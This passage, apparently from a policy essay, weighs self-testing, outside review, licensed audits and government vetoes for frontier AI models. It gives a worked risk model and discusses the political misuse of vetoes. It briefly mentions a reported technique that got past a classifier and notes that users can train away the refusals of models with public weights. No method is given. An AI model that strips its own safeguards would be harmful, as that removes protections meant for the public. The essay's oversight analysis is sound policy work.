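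Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The withdrawal thus produced a real but apparently modest improvement, while customers, including people who used the models to defend computer systems, went almost three weeks without them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

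The administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This raised suspicion about the administration's motives. But the administration also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners that month, which suggests its concern about powerful models extended beyond Anthropic. Because the letter is private and there is no published evaluation, nobody outside the government can tell how much politics mattered.

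Kessler told the committee that companies now know the government has tools to use if they don't follow the path in the president's June executive order. That order lets developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Sharing is formally voluntary, but a company that declines has good reason to worry. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the still unpublished framework for this sharing a de facto licensing system.

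### What a veto adds

Two chances determine how well a regime stops dangerous models. Let m be the chance that the test misses the danger, and r the chance that the developer releases the model even though it failed. A dangerous model gets out if the test misses the danger, or if the test finds it and the release goes ahead anyway:

chance of release = m + (1 − m)r.

The table applies this to four regimes, using invented values. Its last two columns give the average loss to society per model tested, including the cost of stopping safe models. The assumptions are that 20 percent of models are dangerous, that each test wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones, and that r is the same for safe and dangerous models. As in the earlier Heron example, releasing a dangerous model costs society $500 million after subtracting the profit.

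| Regime | m | r | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Average loss if blocking a safe model costs $500 million | Average loss if it costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 58% | $82 million | $63 million |
| Outside review, no veto | 0.2 | 0.4 | 52% | $76 million | $57 million |
| Veto, poor access | 0.5 | 0.05 | 52.5% | $91 million | $60 million |
| Veto, full access | 0.2 | 0.05 | 24% | $62 million | $32 million |

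A veto with poor access does no better than outside review without a veto, because officials can't block a danger they haven't found. The FAA had this problem with the 737 MAX. If the developer loses the whole $500 million when a safe model is blocked, including that cost makes a veto with poor access the most expensive regime in the table.

Better access and a veto also make each other more valuable. Without a veto, improving access enough to reduce m from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the chance of a dangerous release by 18 percentage points, from 70 to 52 percent. With a veto, the same improvement lowers it by 28.5 points. A legislature that can get only one should therefore keep pressing for the other.

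An overcautious agency can cancel out these gains. The full-access veto would do worse than self-testing if it failed more than about 15 percent of safe models and those models never reached the market. A fast appeal matters because it turns that permanent loss into a short delay, which is the difference between the table's last two columns. If Heron's chance of disaster were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, releasing it would have an expected cost to society of $4.5 billion after subtracting the profit, and even a fairly inaccurate veto would be worth having.

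### Objections and replies

Skilled testers are scarce, and a government would compete for them with companies that pay far more. But there are few models to test. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks a government assessment could be faster than building a private auditing industry. If each developer released four frontier models a year and each review took 30 days, a government agency would have fewer than two reviews under way on average. If 100 small updates a year also needed review, it would have about ten. The review requirement therefore has to exclude minor updates, although someone has to check that they are minor.

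External testing also increases the number of people who could leak secrets or lose them to hackers. The agency can reduce this risk by testing models on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. Some risk would remain, but that is a better reason to control testers' access carefully than to deny it.

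A 30-day review delays each launch by up to a month, which can do harm when the model would help people repair software or develop drugs. Developers can work on the next model during the review, so the field as a whole need not slow down as much. Repairs to safeguards shouldn't have to wait for review. Anthropic could block the Amazon technique quickly because it didn't need permission for each change to a classifier.

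Regulators may also become too friendly with the companies they regulate, especially if officials hope to work there later. An approval from such a regulator could be worse than none, since the public would trust it. It would help to make officials wait before joining a company they regulated, publish the reasons for each decision, and have a second team repeat the tests. A law should also make clear that approval doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for some of the unintended harm their models do to others.

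The Fable 5 case makes political misuse the hardest objection to dismiss. An administration could use a veto, or just the threat of one, against a company it dislikes. Congress can make this harder by limiting vetoes to a short list of catastrophic risks and requiring written evidence, a deadline and a right to a quick court appeal. A contribution to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* also calls for independent assessment and published criteria instead of purely internal decisions. These protections would not fully restrain a determined government, but the veto in June had none of them, so refusing to pass a law does not prevent the abuse.

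National rules have little effect on foreign developers. A country can forbid companies to sell an untested foreign model, but it can't stop people from downloading weights published abroad. Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote access to data centres and better protection against theft. These measures might preserve American companies' lead long enough to leave time for testing, but they would not make foreign models safe, which would take agreements with other governments.

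Models with public weights need the strictest test before release, because no agency can recall them and users can train away their refusals. Testers should judge such a model mainly by what it can do without its safeguards. This would make the strongest models harder to publish, which would be a loss to researchers and small companies. A legislature can limit the loss by applying the rule only to models near a threshold of dangerous capability.

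### The regimes compared

| Regime | Sets the test and pass mark | Runs the test | Can stop a release | Internal models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | Developer | Developer | Developer | If the developer chooses | The people who decide have the most to lose from a bad result |
| Outside review by agreement | Developer and evaluator | Both | Developer | If the developer allows it | The developer can limit or end access |
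| Government testing with a veto | Government | Government | Government | If the law includes them | Poor access, too few experts and political misuse |
| Licensed audit | Regulator, through a public standard | Private auditor | Regulator, if the law gives it the power | Well suited to checking them | Auditors may check procedures and miss dangers |
| Approved company testing | Developer proposes, authority approves | Developer | Authority | If the plan includes them | The authority may not notice weak elicitation or missing results |
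| China's content tests | Government | Developer or a firm it hires | Government | Not covered | Tests mostly concern what a model says, not the catastrophes it could help cause |
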